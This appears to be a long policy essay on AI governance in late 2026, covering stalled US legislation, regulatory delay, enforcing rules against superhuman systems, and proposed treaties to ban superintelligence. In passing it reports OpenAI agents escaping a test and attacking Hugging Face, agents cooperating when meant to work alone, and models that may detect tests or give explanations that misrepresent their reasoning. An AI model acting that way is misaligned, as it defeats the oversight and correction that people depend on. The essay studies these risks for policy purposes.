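The Senate had a similar experience. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill as early as the following week. By 29 September the talks had stopped. Ted Cruz, who chaired the committee responsible, said the two parties had not agreed on the bill (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). At the December panel in Washington that Keith covered, none of the three speakers expected a comprehensive federal law within a year.

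Congress evidently stalled because legislators could not agree on whether a bill should override state laws or how much power it should give officials. They could draft a bill in days or weeks, and faster procedures would not settle those disagreements. Another serious incident might, but it could do irreversible harm.

### How far AI could move in 18 months

The duties a law imposes may start long after it passes. Illinois enacted its frontier safety law, SB 315, in July 2026, but the audits it requires don't begin until 2028.

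One way to judge that delay is by growth in the length of task an AI agent can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Bengio and colleagues reported that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. More recently, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), counting tasks that agents complete 80% of the time, and Anthropic estimated roughly four months in *When AI builds itself* (2026). Dividing 18 months by the doubling time gives the number of doublings. The last column applies those doublings to an agent that can already do a 16-hour task.

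| Doubling time | Doublings in 18 months | Growth | A 16-hour limit becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4.5 | About 23-fold | About 360 hours, or nine working weeks |
| 7 months | 2.6 | About 6-fold | About 95 hours, or 12 working days |

Both rates are uncertain because they come from a limited number of models and tasks, and either trend could change. They are based on measurements by METR, which considers its current tasks unreliable for anything above 16 hours, so nobody can currently confirm either figure in the last column.

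Task length also doesn't measure danger. An agent that could spend nine weeks reconciling a company's accounts might be harmless, while OpenAI's agents did their damage in a few days. The calculation shows only that legislators in 2026 were writing rules for systems that could be very different by the time the rules applied.

Delay matters less for some rules than for others. A duty to hire an auditor does not go out of date, because auditors who start work in 2028 will examine the models of 2028. But companies can release models without those audits before 2028, and technical details that legislators fixed in 2026 may by then describe a kind of system that no longer exists.

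### Leaving the details to regulators

Legislators could write broad duties and let a regulator fill in the details, which it can revise without a new statute. Europe's experience suggests that this works only if the details are ready on time. The duties on high-risk systems depended on formal standards that were late. The duties on general-purpose models depended on the Code of Practice, which was ready in July 2025, just before those duties began to apply. A voluntary code is quicker to produce than a formal standard, but companies may have more influence over it.

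American agencies face further delays. White House reviews and public comments can take up to 360 days for an important rule. The Paperwork Reduction Act can add more, because an agency needs approval from the White House budget office before it puts identical questions to ten or more people or companies. Mark and Scher say this approval can take 208 days, but their total omits a 60-day review from their own list of steps, which would bring it to 268. If the length of task that AI can complete doubled every four months, it would more than quadruple in 268 days. Mark and Scher expect that an AI regulator would have to repeat this approval process each time it updated its safety requirements.

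They therefore want Congress to exempt an AI regulator from these steps. Congress can do so expressly, or it can set a deadline too short for the White House review. Agencies often skip steps. A 2012 survey by Congress's auditors found that agencies had issued about a third of their rules without advance notice. But an agency takes a greater risk when it claims an exemption on its own authority than when the statute grants one. During the pandemic, a federal court blocked a rule requiring masks on public transport because health officials had skipped public comment without an adequate reason.

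An exemption from public comment would also sacrifice its benefits, since outsiders notice mistakes. An interim rule keeps some of those benefits, though it normally takes effect before the public has commented. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department issued one in November 2026 to close a loophole that let Chinese AI developers rent restricted chips through data centres abroad. For frontier AI, interim rules seem a better compromise than abolishing comment, because the regulator could act first and correct its errors later.

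### Powers that wait for a trigger

Congress could also grant powers in advance that apply only once a system crosses a threshold. The FRONTIER Act would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The Kill Switch Act would cover systems that cost over $100 million to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year.

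Officials can check such numbers quickly, but the numbers go out of date. Suppose better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year. If a model needs 10²⁶ operations today, an equally capable model would need only about 10²⁵ in two years, well below the FRONTIER Act's threshold. The revenue test, read literally, would exempt every new system at first, because a system that did not exist last year earned nothing last year, and developers often replace their best models within a year.

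A threshold based on what a model can do would track the danger more closely than one based on computing power, but somebody would have to test the model, which might detect the test. A sensible law would use computing power to decide which models officials inspect, let the regulator lower the computing threshold as methods improve, and use evidence of dangerous abilities to decide which models to stop.

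Under most of the enacted rules, a company may go ahead until somebody stops it, so a slow regulator exposes the public to more risk. Under the approval scheme that Mark and Scher examine, the company would have to wait for permission, so a slow regulator would delay the model instead. American nuclear regulation similarly requires a permit to build a reactor and a licence to operate it. People would wait longer for the model's benefits, and companies would press for quick decisions, but the pacing problem would no longer favour the developer. Of these remedies, approval in advance best answers the objection about speed, although Congress would first have to pass it and it would have to meet the constitutional limits on licensing speech.

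### Law that already exists

Judges can apply existing law, such as negligence, to new technologies without waiting for a statute. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, four months after the attack, while Congress was still discussing its bills.

Courts can accept a case at once, but they may take years to decide it. If the parties settle, as they did in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, other developers learn little about what the law requires. Existing law also helps prevent a catastrophe only indirectly, if punishing developers for smaller accidents makes them fix the same weaknesses in time.

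### Could AI help regulators keep up?

Officials could also use AI to work faster. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, expects them to delegate more work to AI as it improves, and looks to administrative law for rules about when they should. Legislatures already delegate to agencies that know more than they do and may pursue their own purposes, for example because an industry has captured the agency. Caputo argues that officials who rely on an AI system face the same problems of unequal knowledge and differing purposes.

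Courts and legislatures manage agencies in several ways that he would adapt to AI. Congress has to give an agency a clear principle to follow. The agency has to consider the evidence and the public's comments and give its true reasons. A judge who can't assess the science can still check whether the agency did these things.

In one of Caputo's examples, an AI system could study what models can do and how they might cause harm in the outside world, then propose the threshold at which a developer must run a full safety evaluation. An accountable person might still have to accept or reject the proposal. In another, an AI system would decide where a company's testers should look for dangerous behaviour, and people would approve any large change of direction. Caputo suggests that people should design the most critical risk thresholds themselves, or at least supervise the work closely.

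AI could save officials time when they gather evidence, draft rules and sort thousands of comments. It would do little to shorten the 360 days of reviews and comment periods, because those steps exist to give people time to read and respond. Regulators would still need exemptions or interim rules.

The comparison with agencies is weakest on oversight. A court can question officials about their reasons, and a government can dismiss them, but an AI system can write a convincing explanation that does not match how it reached its answer. Caputo hopes that tools for examining a model's internal workings, and monitoring of its written reasoning, will eventually reveal more than courts can learn about a human agency. But in WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute says of frontier models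 that "it's getting harder to understand why they're doing what they're doing".

A regulator could also face a conflict of interest, because it might have to rent its AI system from a company it regulates. If the system had the same faults as the models it assessed, it could overlook those faults or set a threshold slightly too high, and an official in a hurry might approve the result. Checking the work more carefully would reduce the time saved. Caputo calls his analysis preliminary, and it offers legal analogies, not a trial of the method. For now, it better supports using AI to prepare a regulator's decisions than letting AI make them.

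### The danger of hurrying

Some critics worry instead that legislators in a hurry will write bad laws and be stuck with them. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) relays concerns that the bill is a knee-jerk reaction to a single incident. In the same article, Adam Thierer warns of "a sort of false baseline of safety", in which companies do only what the government requires, when they might otherwise have competed to be safer.

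The Kill Switch Act is a good example for these critics. According to Broadband Breakfast, it would cover only incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and only systems a company offers to others. The Hugging Face attack began in a structured test and involved a model OpenAI had not released, so the bill might not cover the incident that prompted it. A few more weeks of drafting could have fixed this problem, and the committee can still fix it.

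Thierer's point about the baseline is less persuasive. Companies were free to compete on safety before July 2026, and OpenAI's test environment still failed. A legal minimum might discourage a careful company from doing more, but it would also bind the careless ones, and one careless company could cause a catastrophe.

Recent examples also suggest that early laws can be changed. Colorado passed its AI Act in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026. The EU proposed and adopted its postponement in only seven months. But both changes gave companies lighter duties or more time. Strengthening a weak law may be harder, because the companies that benefit from it will defend it. For existential risk, a hurried law that is too lenient may therefore be a more lasting mistake than one that is too strict. Legislators could reduce this problem by giving the regulator power to tighten technical requirements and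 by setting a date on which they must review the rest of the law.

### Slowing AI down to give law time

If law cannot speed up enough, governments could try to slow AI down. Irreplaceable, an American campaign group modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, wants to halt all frontier AI development. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, told the Associated Press that a pause would give Congress enough time to write good legislation. The idea may have some popular appeal, since 64% of Americans polled in September 2026 thought AI was developing too fast.

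Even a partial slowdown would give regulators more time to test each generation of models before the next arrived. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubled every eight months instead of every four, it would grow about fivefold in 18 months rather than 23-fold.

A compulsory pause would give Congress more time to write rules, but the pause also requires a law, which Congress would have to pass quickly. That could be easier than passing the full rules quickly, because a pause can be much simpler. The bill from Sanders and Casar would stop work above a fixed amount of computing power. Congress would have to agree on that limit and on the case for stopping, but not yet on how to test a model or whom to license. Agreement would still be hard to reach, because a pause would cost developers far more than an audit.

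More time does not guarantee better law either. Senate Democrats formed a working group on AI in 2023, and three years later Senator John Hickenlooper, a Democrat, conceded that "there's a perception that we haven't done anything", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. A pause with a fixed end date could expire before Congress had made any progress, and developers who disliked the proposed rules would have a reason to wait it out. The Sanders–Casar bill avoids this by making its pause last until a new department has written the safety rules. Developers would then want the rules finished quickly, but they would also have a reason to press for weak ones.

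## Is law too weak to bind superhuman systems and rival states?

A law that passes in time can still fail if nobody can enforce it, and critics give three reasons to expect this. A system far more capable than people might get around any rule people write, criminals and secret projects would ignore rules that honest companies obey, and one country's law does not bind a rival that is building the same technology. Each objection needs its own answer, because a measure that stops a criminal gang may not stop a foreign government.

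### When a system is more capable than its overseers

To enforce a law, officials must find out what somebody did, understand it well enough to judge it, and impose a penalty that hurts. They often manage this against cleverer opponents. A tax inspector may know less than a company's accountants, but she can demand the books, hire an expert and ask a court to freeze the company's bank account. Researchers use the term "capability asymmetry" for a gap in ability between an AI system and the people or institutions meant to oversee it. If the gap were large enough, officials might still hold all of these powers legally but be unable to use any of them.

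Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, imagines a superintelligent system with limited public powers, such as checking whether states comply with a treaty. Human institutions can override or dissolve it, and they have to renew its mandate at intervals. He also assumes that it at least tries to do its job, so the failures he finds do not come from misalignment. He judges the arrangement on six dimensions.

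| Dimension | What it requires | Problem with a far more capable system | Rost's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens can assess the reasons for a decision | Nobody can follow the reasoning, even with full access to it | Structural; needs new political theory |
| Accountability | The system explains itself and faces consequences | Overseers cannot evaluate the explanation | Depends on technical progress |
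| Corrigibility | People can correct it or shut it down | It must accept limits it could overcome | Depends on technical progress, though this is contested |
| Non-domination | People can contest what it does | They keep a formal veto that they cannot use | Structural; needs new political theory |
| Subsidiarity | It handles only what lower levels of government cannot | Its good results tempt them to hand over more | Structural; better institutions might repair it |
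| Resilience | Its failures stay contained | Everything depends on a single system | Structural; better institutions might repair it |

The four structural failures would persist no matter how engineers built the system. Rost suggests legal boundaries enforced by an independent body for subsidiarity, and several systems that check one another for resilience, although OpenAI's agents cooperated in July when they were supposed to work alone. He thinks legitimacy and non-domination need new theory because existing theory assumes that people can follow their rulers' reasoning well enough to challenge it.

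This claim is stronger than the claim that AI systems are hard to inspect. In 2016, Wisconsin's highest court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, even though its maker kept the method secret. Disclosing the method could have solved that problem, but disclosure would not help if no human could understand an AI system's reasoning.

Rost's most useful finding is that legitimacy, accountability and non-domination, which seem to be independent checks, would all weaken together with a superintelligent system, because each depends on people being able to evaluate what the system does. By contrast, if a central bank explains its decisions badly, legislators can still question its governor and refuse to reappoint her. If three independent checks each miss a serious abuse 10% of the time, all three will miss the same abuse only once in 1,000 cases.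 But if all three rely on the same experts' understanding of the system, and those experts are wrong 10% of the time, all three could fail in one case in ten.

Rost writes about AI that governs people, but a regulator supervising a superhuman system would have the same weakness. An auditor, a court and a parliamentary committee would add less protection than they seemed to if they all relied on one laboratory's account of its model.

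Part of Rost's result is true by definition, however, because he calls an asymmetry "radical" once overseers can no longer evaluate the system well enough to keep the checks working. We can't learn from his analysis how capable a system would have to be to reach that point. Checking something is also often easier than doing it. A mathematician can verify a proof she could never have found, and an investigator can establish that an agent entered a server without understanding how it got in. The law could therefore allow powerful systems to act only in ways that people can verify. That would make the systems somewhat less useful, and it would work only while they could not tamper with the evidence.

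### AI systems that use and make law

A capable system might also change the law instead of breaking it. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) expects AI agents to use legal tools such as contracts and lawsuits for their own tasks, perhaps through people they hire. He also expects them to write, interpret and enforce laws. This has already begun on a small scale. In 2023, a Brazilian city passed a law about water meters that ChatGPT had written. The United Arab Emirates has said it plans to use AI to draft national laws, and some American federal judges have used AI to research cases and draft opinions.

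An agent that helps write or enforce rules for AI could weaken them. Kolt's example is an agent that drafts lenient cryptocurrency regulations, which make it easier for AI agents to move money. Even without a conspiracy, an agent that drafts a statute and another that interprets it may run on the same model and share its faults, because only a few companies make the leading models. Kolt also points out that Anthropic credits several Claude models with helping to write Claude's constitution, including first drafts of some passages.

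People might also lose control of law if it became too fast and complex for them to follow. AI systems could issue rules faster than anyone can learn them, or demand precautions that no human could take. Kolt fears that people would eventually be unable to take part in their own legal system. If that became permanent, it could amount to a loss of control even without an AI attack or escape.

Ordinary punishment may not work on AI agents. A court could order someone to delete an agent, confiscate its assets or ban it from certain work. But Kolt doubts that developers would want to build in penalties that cost them business, or that anyone could impose them on an agent more capable than people. It is also unclear whether the threat of punishment would affect an agent whose motives differ from those of humans and companies. Salib and Goldstein propose offering such systems enforceable bargains,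 but this would work only if the systems had something to gain from the courts.

One reply is that law already deals with companies and governments, which know more and can do more than any individual. Kolt considers law's record mixed because companies have often shaped the law to suit themselves. Companies also act through people whom a court can question and imprison, which makes the comparison less reassuring for AI. For now, legislatures decide whether AI may draft or enforce their laws, and they can keep a human responsible for each decision. If they gave AI that authority, reclaiming it would be much harder once officials had forgotten how to do the work.

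### Acting before the system exists

Law may not have to bind a superintelligent system, because it can bind the people who would build one while they still need staff, money, electricity and chips. An engineer who fears prison may refuse to start a forbidden training run, and a supplier may refuse to sell the hardware. To enforce such a ban, officials need to know that a run is taking place, which is much easier than understanding the system it would produce.

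Governments can also act on a finished model while people still control it. Scribner reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline. Mythos later returned in a limited form after the company added safeguards. The department could give orders to the company that ran the models, so it did not have to outwit the models themselves.

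This answer stops working once a system can obtain its own money and computing power. It also requires legislators to forbid the right activity in advance, which is difficult because developers often discover what a model can do only after training it. And people who break the law could use AI to hide from investigators long before any system escapes. The capability gap between superhuman systems and regulators is therefore a good reason to regulate early rather than to dismiss regulation as useless.

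### People who ignore the rules

The Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, raises a different objection in *Why Corporate Regulation Cannot Safeguard Against AI Existential Risks*. The paper distinguishes accidents, in which systems escape human control, from deliberate misuse. It argues that public debate concentrates on "Terminator scenarios" and neglects the more pressing threat from malicious people. Rules for companies seem a poor defence against deliberate misuse, because malicious people will not apply for licences or publish safety plans.

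The objection is weak against rules meant to prevent accidents. The agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to a well-known company with offices, assets and lawyers, and safety rules can bind such a company. The objection is stronger when a criminal group or secret project deliberately builds a dangerous system, or builds one carelessly and loses control of it.

But lawbreakers still need suppliers, most of whom obey the law. Llerena (2023), in *Global Governance of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence*, explains that training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips working together for months. Most of the companies that design the best chips are in the United States or allied countries, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all advanced chips. TSMC depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML. Llerena cites an estimate that developing the same system with older or general-purpose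 chips can cost tens to thousands of times more.

Such a project would be hard to hide. As a rough estimate, if a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, a training run of 10²⁶ operations, California's threshold, would keep about 32,000 chips busy for 90 days. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the site would draw about 45 megawatts, roughly as much as 37,000 American homes. Chip sellers, the electricity company and satellites could all provide evidence of it. Better chips would reduce these numbers, but a criminal gang would still struggle to assemble the equipment unnoticed.

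Someone who starts with a finished model could need far less computing. If retraining it took a ten-thousandth as much, eight of the same chips, which fit in one server, could do the work in about five weeks. *Call Me A Radical* (Phillips, 2026) reports that on 1 December 2026 Amazon unveiled Ergo, a model with 1.1 trillion parameters that anyone can download and modify. Nothing suggests that Ergo could cause a catastrophe, but if a company released a model that could, controls on large training runs would come too late.

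CEI is therefore right that some dangerous work would escape corporate regulation, but its conclusion doesn't follow. Criminals who can't train a frontier model have to steal or download one, so their options depend on how well companies protect model weights and which models companies publish. Rules on law-abiding companies are one of the main ways to keep dangerous models away from everyone else. These rules offer much less protection against a secret government project, because a government can buy or make its own chips and exempt itself from its own laws.

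### Why states race

A state that slows its developers down may fall behind one that does not, which Scribner describes as a prisoner's dilemma. Llerena gives a reason this problem may be less severe between states. If a system that escapes control could kill everyone, every government has an interest in stopping such systems, whichever country builds them.

Whether a government sees it that way depends on how dangerous it thinks the race is. Suppose a state values winning at 10, losing at −10 and a catastrophe at −100. A cautious government puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% if one state races and 15% if both do, while a sceptical one puts it at 1% and 1.5%. If both race, each is equally likely to win. The table shows what each government can expect.

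| Government and choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Cautious, holds back** | 0 | −19 |
| **Cautious, races** | −1 | −15 |
| **Sceptical, holds back** | 0 | −10.9 |
| **Sceptical, races** | 8.9 | −1.5 |

The cautious government does best by copying its rival. It would keep an agreement if it thought the chance of its rival cheating was below 20%, and race otherwise, so it needs good information more than threats. The sceptical government would race whatever its rival did, so only a penalty could make it keep an agreement. If inspectors caught half of all violations, the penalty would have to be about 18, nearly twice the value of winning.

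The numbers are invented, but the example shows why evidence about the danger matters to diplomacy. If evidence persuaded a sceptical government of the danger, its rival could mainly reassure it instead of having to deter it. The example also shows why a unilateral pause is hard to defend, since even a government that feared catastrophe would join a race it could not stop.

### What a treaty would have to contain

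An agreement to stop the race needs a limit that both sides understand, a way to check compliance, and a penalty for cheating that outweighs the gains.

The limit is hard to define because officials cannot measure superintelligence directly. Treaty drafters, like some domestic legislators, have therefore used computing power as a proxy. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposes a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, using principles from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has since published a more detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitored those above 10²². The ceiling is a tenth of the level at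 which the EU presumes systemic risk, so it would stop companies from training new models on today's scale, though people could keep using existing ones.

To verify compliance, the institute's draft would track AI chips and require owners to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips in a monitored facility. At the speed assumed above, 16 chips would take about five years to complete 10²⁴ operations, so anyone trying to cheat would have to link many small clusters or hide a large one. The drafters call their thresholds guesses that need more study, and they expect negotiators to settle the inspection details separately, as states did for nuclear safeguards.

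Counting chips is not enough, though, because the same chip can serve customers one day and train a forbidden model the next. Inspectors would have to establish what the chips were doing without learning military or commercial secrets. The draft also restricts research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify. That is a sensible precaution against people finding ways to train with less computing power, but it would be hard to enforce, because a few researchers could work on such methods in private without large facilities.

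Under the draft treaty, members would first respond to cheating with measures such as sanctions, travel bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they could sabotage a dangerous project or destroy its hardware by force. This is the most troubling part of the proposal. A threat to bomb a data centre may deter a weak state, but carrying it out against a nuclear power could start the kind of war that the treaty's supporters also want to avoid. Inspections that detect cheating early enough for trade measures to work would be safer.

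### What arms control has achieved

States have agreed to forgo powerful weapons before, with mixed results.

| Agreement | What it forbids | Checks | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | New nuclear-armed states | International inspections | Nine states have the weapons; North Korea joined, left and tested one |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | All biological weapons | No inspections | The Soviet Union secretly ran a huge programme |
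| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, 1987 | A class of American and Soviet missiles | Inspections on each other's territory | The two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles; the United States left in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | All chemical weapons | International inspections | Members destroyed all declared stockpiles by 2023, but Syria used sarin after joining |

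The nuclear treaty did better than many people expected. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. The treaty's best-known early failure was in Iraq. Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors visited the nuclear sites that Iraq had declared, while Iraq pursued a bomb elsewhere. Inspectors later gained broader powers to look for undeclared work. To avoid a similar gap, an AI treaty could require chips to be tracked from the factory, instead of relying on governments to declare their data centres.

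The biological weapons treaty shows the risk of banning research without inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then employed tens of thousands of people in a secret weapons programme. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat for years. AI research poses a similar problem because, as in biology, the same laboratory can do peaceful and dangerous work. Large training runs are easier to count and locate than research, so a treaty is more likely to succeed if it mainly limits those runs.

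Llerena notes that nuclear experts have cautioned against copying their inspection agency for AI because the technologies differ. Enriched uranium has limited uses and has to be physically moved, while AI chips are commercial products and a finished model is a file that can be sent electronically. The nuclear treaty also let five states keep their weapons while the rest promised not to build any. A ban on superintelligence would require the United States and China to give up a race that each thinks it might win. The missile treaty is a better precedent, because two hostile powers gave up a valuable weapon and allowed each other's inspectors in, though it also shows that such a bargain can end when trust fails.

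### Diplomacy in late 2026

By December 2026, governments had agreed to talk about advanced AI but not to limit what anyone may build. In September, the United States and China announced a dialogue on its risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents to each other, as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The two governments used different names for the dialogue. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House calling it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese government called it an AI dialogue.

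The difference affects what a treaty would ban. President Trump uses "super intelligence" as a new name for AI in general, including systems that exist today, so a treaty that banned superintelligence in his sense would ban chatbots. When Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen on 19 November, they discussed the subject but not a specific definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

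The two sides did agree at the summit to establish the "minimum guardrails" of that headline. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said beforehand that he expected them to share methods for testing models before release. Afterwards he announced that both leaders wanted a human involved in any major military operation, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Human involvement would reduce the danger of an automated war, but it would not stop either country from training a dangerous model, and no one has announced a way to verify that humans are involved.

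The incident channel may be more useful. If escaped agents from one country attacked the other's power grid, each government would need to know quickly that it was an accident. But the channel can only provide that warning if the country responsible knows what happened and is willing to admit it. OpenAI took more than a week to link its own agents to the break-in at Hugging Face.

Trump has also rejected the kind of agreement that campaigners want. On the day he met Xi, he told Asian and Pacific leaders that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation" of the technology (Asianet Newsable, *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*). Xi publicly favours international rules more than Trump does. He told Trump that AI should remain under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).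 In July, he had called for a "symphony of international cooperation" (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). But Xi also wants countries to share open models widely, which would make a treaty that relied on controlling chips less effective.

Shortly before the summit, the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. Bessent thinks China is many years behind in making its own. If he is right, the United States and its allies have leverage from their control of hardware, and they have reason to negotiate now because they may later lose it. But China may see a treaty enforced through chips as a way to make its disadvantage permanent.

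In September, the UN rights chief, Volker Türk, called on the countries that host AI developers or belong to their supply chains to agree on red lines, with independent verification in place of companies' own reports. The Next Web points out that the Human Rights Council, where he spoke, can't bind states. An earlier appeal, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, had asked governments to agree on binding limits and an enforcement body by the end of 2026. More than 200 public figures, including ten Nobel laureates, signed it. Governments had reached no such agreement when Türk spoke, and Trump's position makes one very unlikely before the deadline.

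Some developers have moved towards limits of their own. Dario Amodei urged the industry in September to pace its development, and Phillips reports that on 30 November he called for a legal speed limit on AI that builds itself. Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research to improve its successors. The same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed "evolving limits" on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people. They wanted shared standards so that careful developers would not be at a disadvantage.

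These proposals help governments that want a treaty, because companies that support common limits are less likely to lobby against them. But a six-week delay gives negotiators little time. TechRadar also notes that OpenAI's limits would rise as safety methods improved, whereas Bernie Sanders wants a permanent ban. A rising limit is easier for states to accept, but someone would have to decide when the methods are good enough, and states that distrust each other would have to accept that decision.

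Campaigners for a ban think waiting for such decisions is too dangerous. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, argues that governments should act now instead of waiting for another warning. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, links the campaign's bills in Britain and the United States to fears that powerful systems will escape human control. More than 133,000 people have signed a Future of Life Institute statement calling for international action, according to Rost. The campaign has shown that a ban has support, but neither of the two governments that matter most has adopted one.

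### Would a ban fail, or give somebody too much power?

The simplest objection to an international ban is that someone will cheat. A fixed computing limit would also go out of date, as a statute's threshold would. If the computing needed for the same result fell by two-thirds a year, then after four years a run of 10²⁴ operations could produce what takes about 8 × 10²⁵ today, close to the level at which California's frontier law applies. Unless the ban on research prevented such gains, the limit would have to fall repeatedly, until it affected ordinary businesses and universities.

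Even an imperfectly enforced treaty would give safety researchers more time if it made secret projects slower, smaller and more expensive. The more serious objection is that a ban might stop careful developers and leave the work to careless ones. That would be a danger under a treaty with weak inspections, which is why the biological weapons treaty is a bad model. Good inspections would force a secret project to stay small, making it less likely to overtake everybody else before someone finds it.

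Critics also fear that a ban would concentrate power. Officials who could monitor every large computer would have an extraordinary means of surveillance, and a government that claimed an exemption for defence research could end up with the only advanced AI. Kolt was not writing about a ban, but his warning that AI could detect and punish even trivial offences applies here. Such automated enforcement would give whoever controlled it unprecedented legal power and make unjust laws harder to resist. Using a superintelligent system to police the treaty would raise all of Rost's problems again.

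An unrestricted race would concentrate power too, since the winner might dominate every other country and company. Türk complained in September that "a handful of men have almost unlimited power over AI". Either choice therefore concentrates power, but a treaty at least lets governments divide it in advance. One body could keep the register of chips, a second could inspect them, and member states could vote on penalties. Inspectors could look for large training runs without reading what users wrote. The most important safeguard would be to apply the ban equally to the states that enforce it, because a government that could keep building in secret would give its rivals a reason to do the same.
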